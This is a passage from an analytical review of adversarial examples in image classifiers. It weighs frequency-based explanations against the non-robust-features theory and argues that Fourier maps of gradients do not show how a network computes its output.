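They trained ten models per dataset with different values of λ. On TinyImageNet and ImageNet, more weight on low frequencies raised robustness and lowered ordinary accuracy, though on ImageNet robustness fell steeply at λ = 0.9. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose a little at first and then fell steeply. These results fit their gradient maps, which show sensitivity to high frequencies on CIFAR-10 and to low and middle frequencies on ImageNet. Training helped most when it covered the frequencies the standard model was sensitive to.

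This is the best evidence that frequency maps help us understand the causes of robustness. It indicates where a defence must act, but it doesn't explain why standard training produced the sensitivity.

### Fragile features or fine waves?

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) explains vulnerability without referring to frequency. It attributes adversarial examples to non-robust features, which are patterns in the data that predict the label well but that a small perturbation can reverse. For a label y of +1 or −1, a feature f is useful if y × f(x) is positive on average, and robust if the average stays positive after the worst allowed perturbation. In the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, the mean of the weak features is useful but not robust.

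Their central experiment trained networks on adversarial images with the "wrong" labels. If an attack made a network call a picture of a dog "cat", the picture went into the new training set labelled "cat", although people still saw a dog. A new network trained only on such pictures classified ordinary photographs well. This worked when the new labels were random, and also when they followed a fixed rule that made the visible object a consistent but misleading clue. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that really help to recognise cats. In a second experiment, ordinary training on images containing only robust features produced fairly robust networks.

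On this account, a standard model is sensitive to faint patterns because using them improves its accuracy. A gradient map can't show this cause, because sensitivity to a useful but fragile pattern looks the same on the map as sensitivity that comes from a meaningless quirk of the weights.

Some attacks may use non-robust features, while others may exploit blind spots of one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates the two and calls the second kind "adversarial bugs". *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) re-examines the theory of non-robust features across several training methods and rejects the idea that the features are real. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether such features are real properties of the world or artefacts, and cites experiments in which people guessed a machine's labels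 for some adversarial images more often than chance would predict.

Non-robust features can have low frequencies as well as high ones. Frequency describes the scale of a pattern, whereas a pattern is non-robust if it helps predict the label but an attacker can reverse it within their budget. A broad, faint change in brightness can meet both conditions, and a fine wave can fail the first because it is unrelated to any label.

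Wang and colleagues tried to connect the two. They altered a random CIFAR-10 picture until a network's internal representation of it matched that of a target picture. The differences were mostly at low frequencies with an adversarially trained network, and at middle frequencies with a standard one. They conclude that robust features are low-frequency. This follows if they compared the altered picture with the starting picture, as they say in the caption, because the differences then show what had to change for the representations to match. But in the text they describe comparing it with the target picture, and those differences would show what could vary without affecting the match.

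A cleaner test would repeat the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues with attacks limited to one frequency band at a time. If a network learned to recognise cats from perturbations in one band but learned nothing from those in another, only the first band would contain useful fragile features.

### Does the model use waves, or does the analyst?

All the frequency accounts describe the gradient as a sum of Fourier waves. The basis trick of Krishnamachari and colleagues works for any unitary transform, so the same gradient has equally exact descriptions in many other bases. For the gradient (3, −1, 3, −1), three of them are:

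| Basis | Coefficients of the gradient |
|---|---|
| Pixels | 3, −1, 3, −1 |
| Fourier waves | 2, 0, 4, 0 |
| Haar wavelets | 2, 0, 2.83, 2.83 |

The Fourier description has one strong fine wave across the whole row, and the Haar description has two separate local contrasts. A fourth basis could include the gradient's own direction as one of its patterns, so that a single coefficient of 4.47 would describe the whole gradient. All four bases give the same total power of 20, and the gradient gives no reason to prefer one.

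The maps also cannot show how the network computes its score. One program could multiply the four pixels by 3, −1, 3 and −1 and add the results. Another could take the DFT, then add twice the zero-frequency coefficient to four times the highest-frequency one. Only the second program uses waves, but both give the same score for every input, so any map made from their inputs and outputs is the same for both.

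A convolution with a stride of 1 passes each wave on at the same frequency, which is a reason to expect waves to be useful. But the layers between convolutions change the frequencies. Karantzas and colleagues illustrate this by squaring a signal made of two waves with frequencies a and b. The result contains a constant level and waves at 2a, 2b, a + b and a − b, but no wave at a or b. ReLUs also create new frequencies. After a few layers, activity at one frequency may come from input waves at quite different ones.

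A tidy average spectrum isn't evidence that the model uses waves either. If a network responds to the same small patterns wherever they appear, and objects can be anywhere in its pictures, its gradients have similar statistics at every position. It follows mathematically that, for patterns that wrap around at the edges, Fourier waves are the most compact basis for describing the gradients as a group. This would be true even for a network made entirely of local edge detectors.

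Karantzas and colleagues suggest that future work learn the features instead of fixing them as Fourier waves. Researchers could then compare bases by how well each predicts new attacks with the same number of coefficients. The most predictive basis would best describe the network's sensitivity, but it would not show that the network itself works with such patterns. Showing that would require finding the internal filters that respond to them, disabling those filters, and checking that the vulnerability falls while the rest of the network's behaviour stays much the same.
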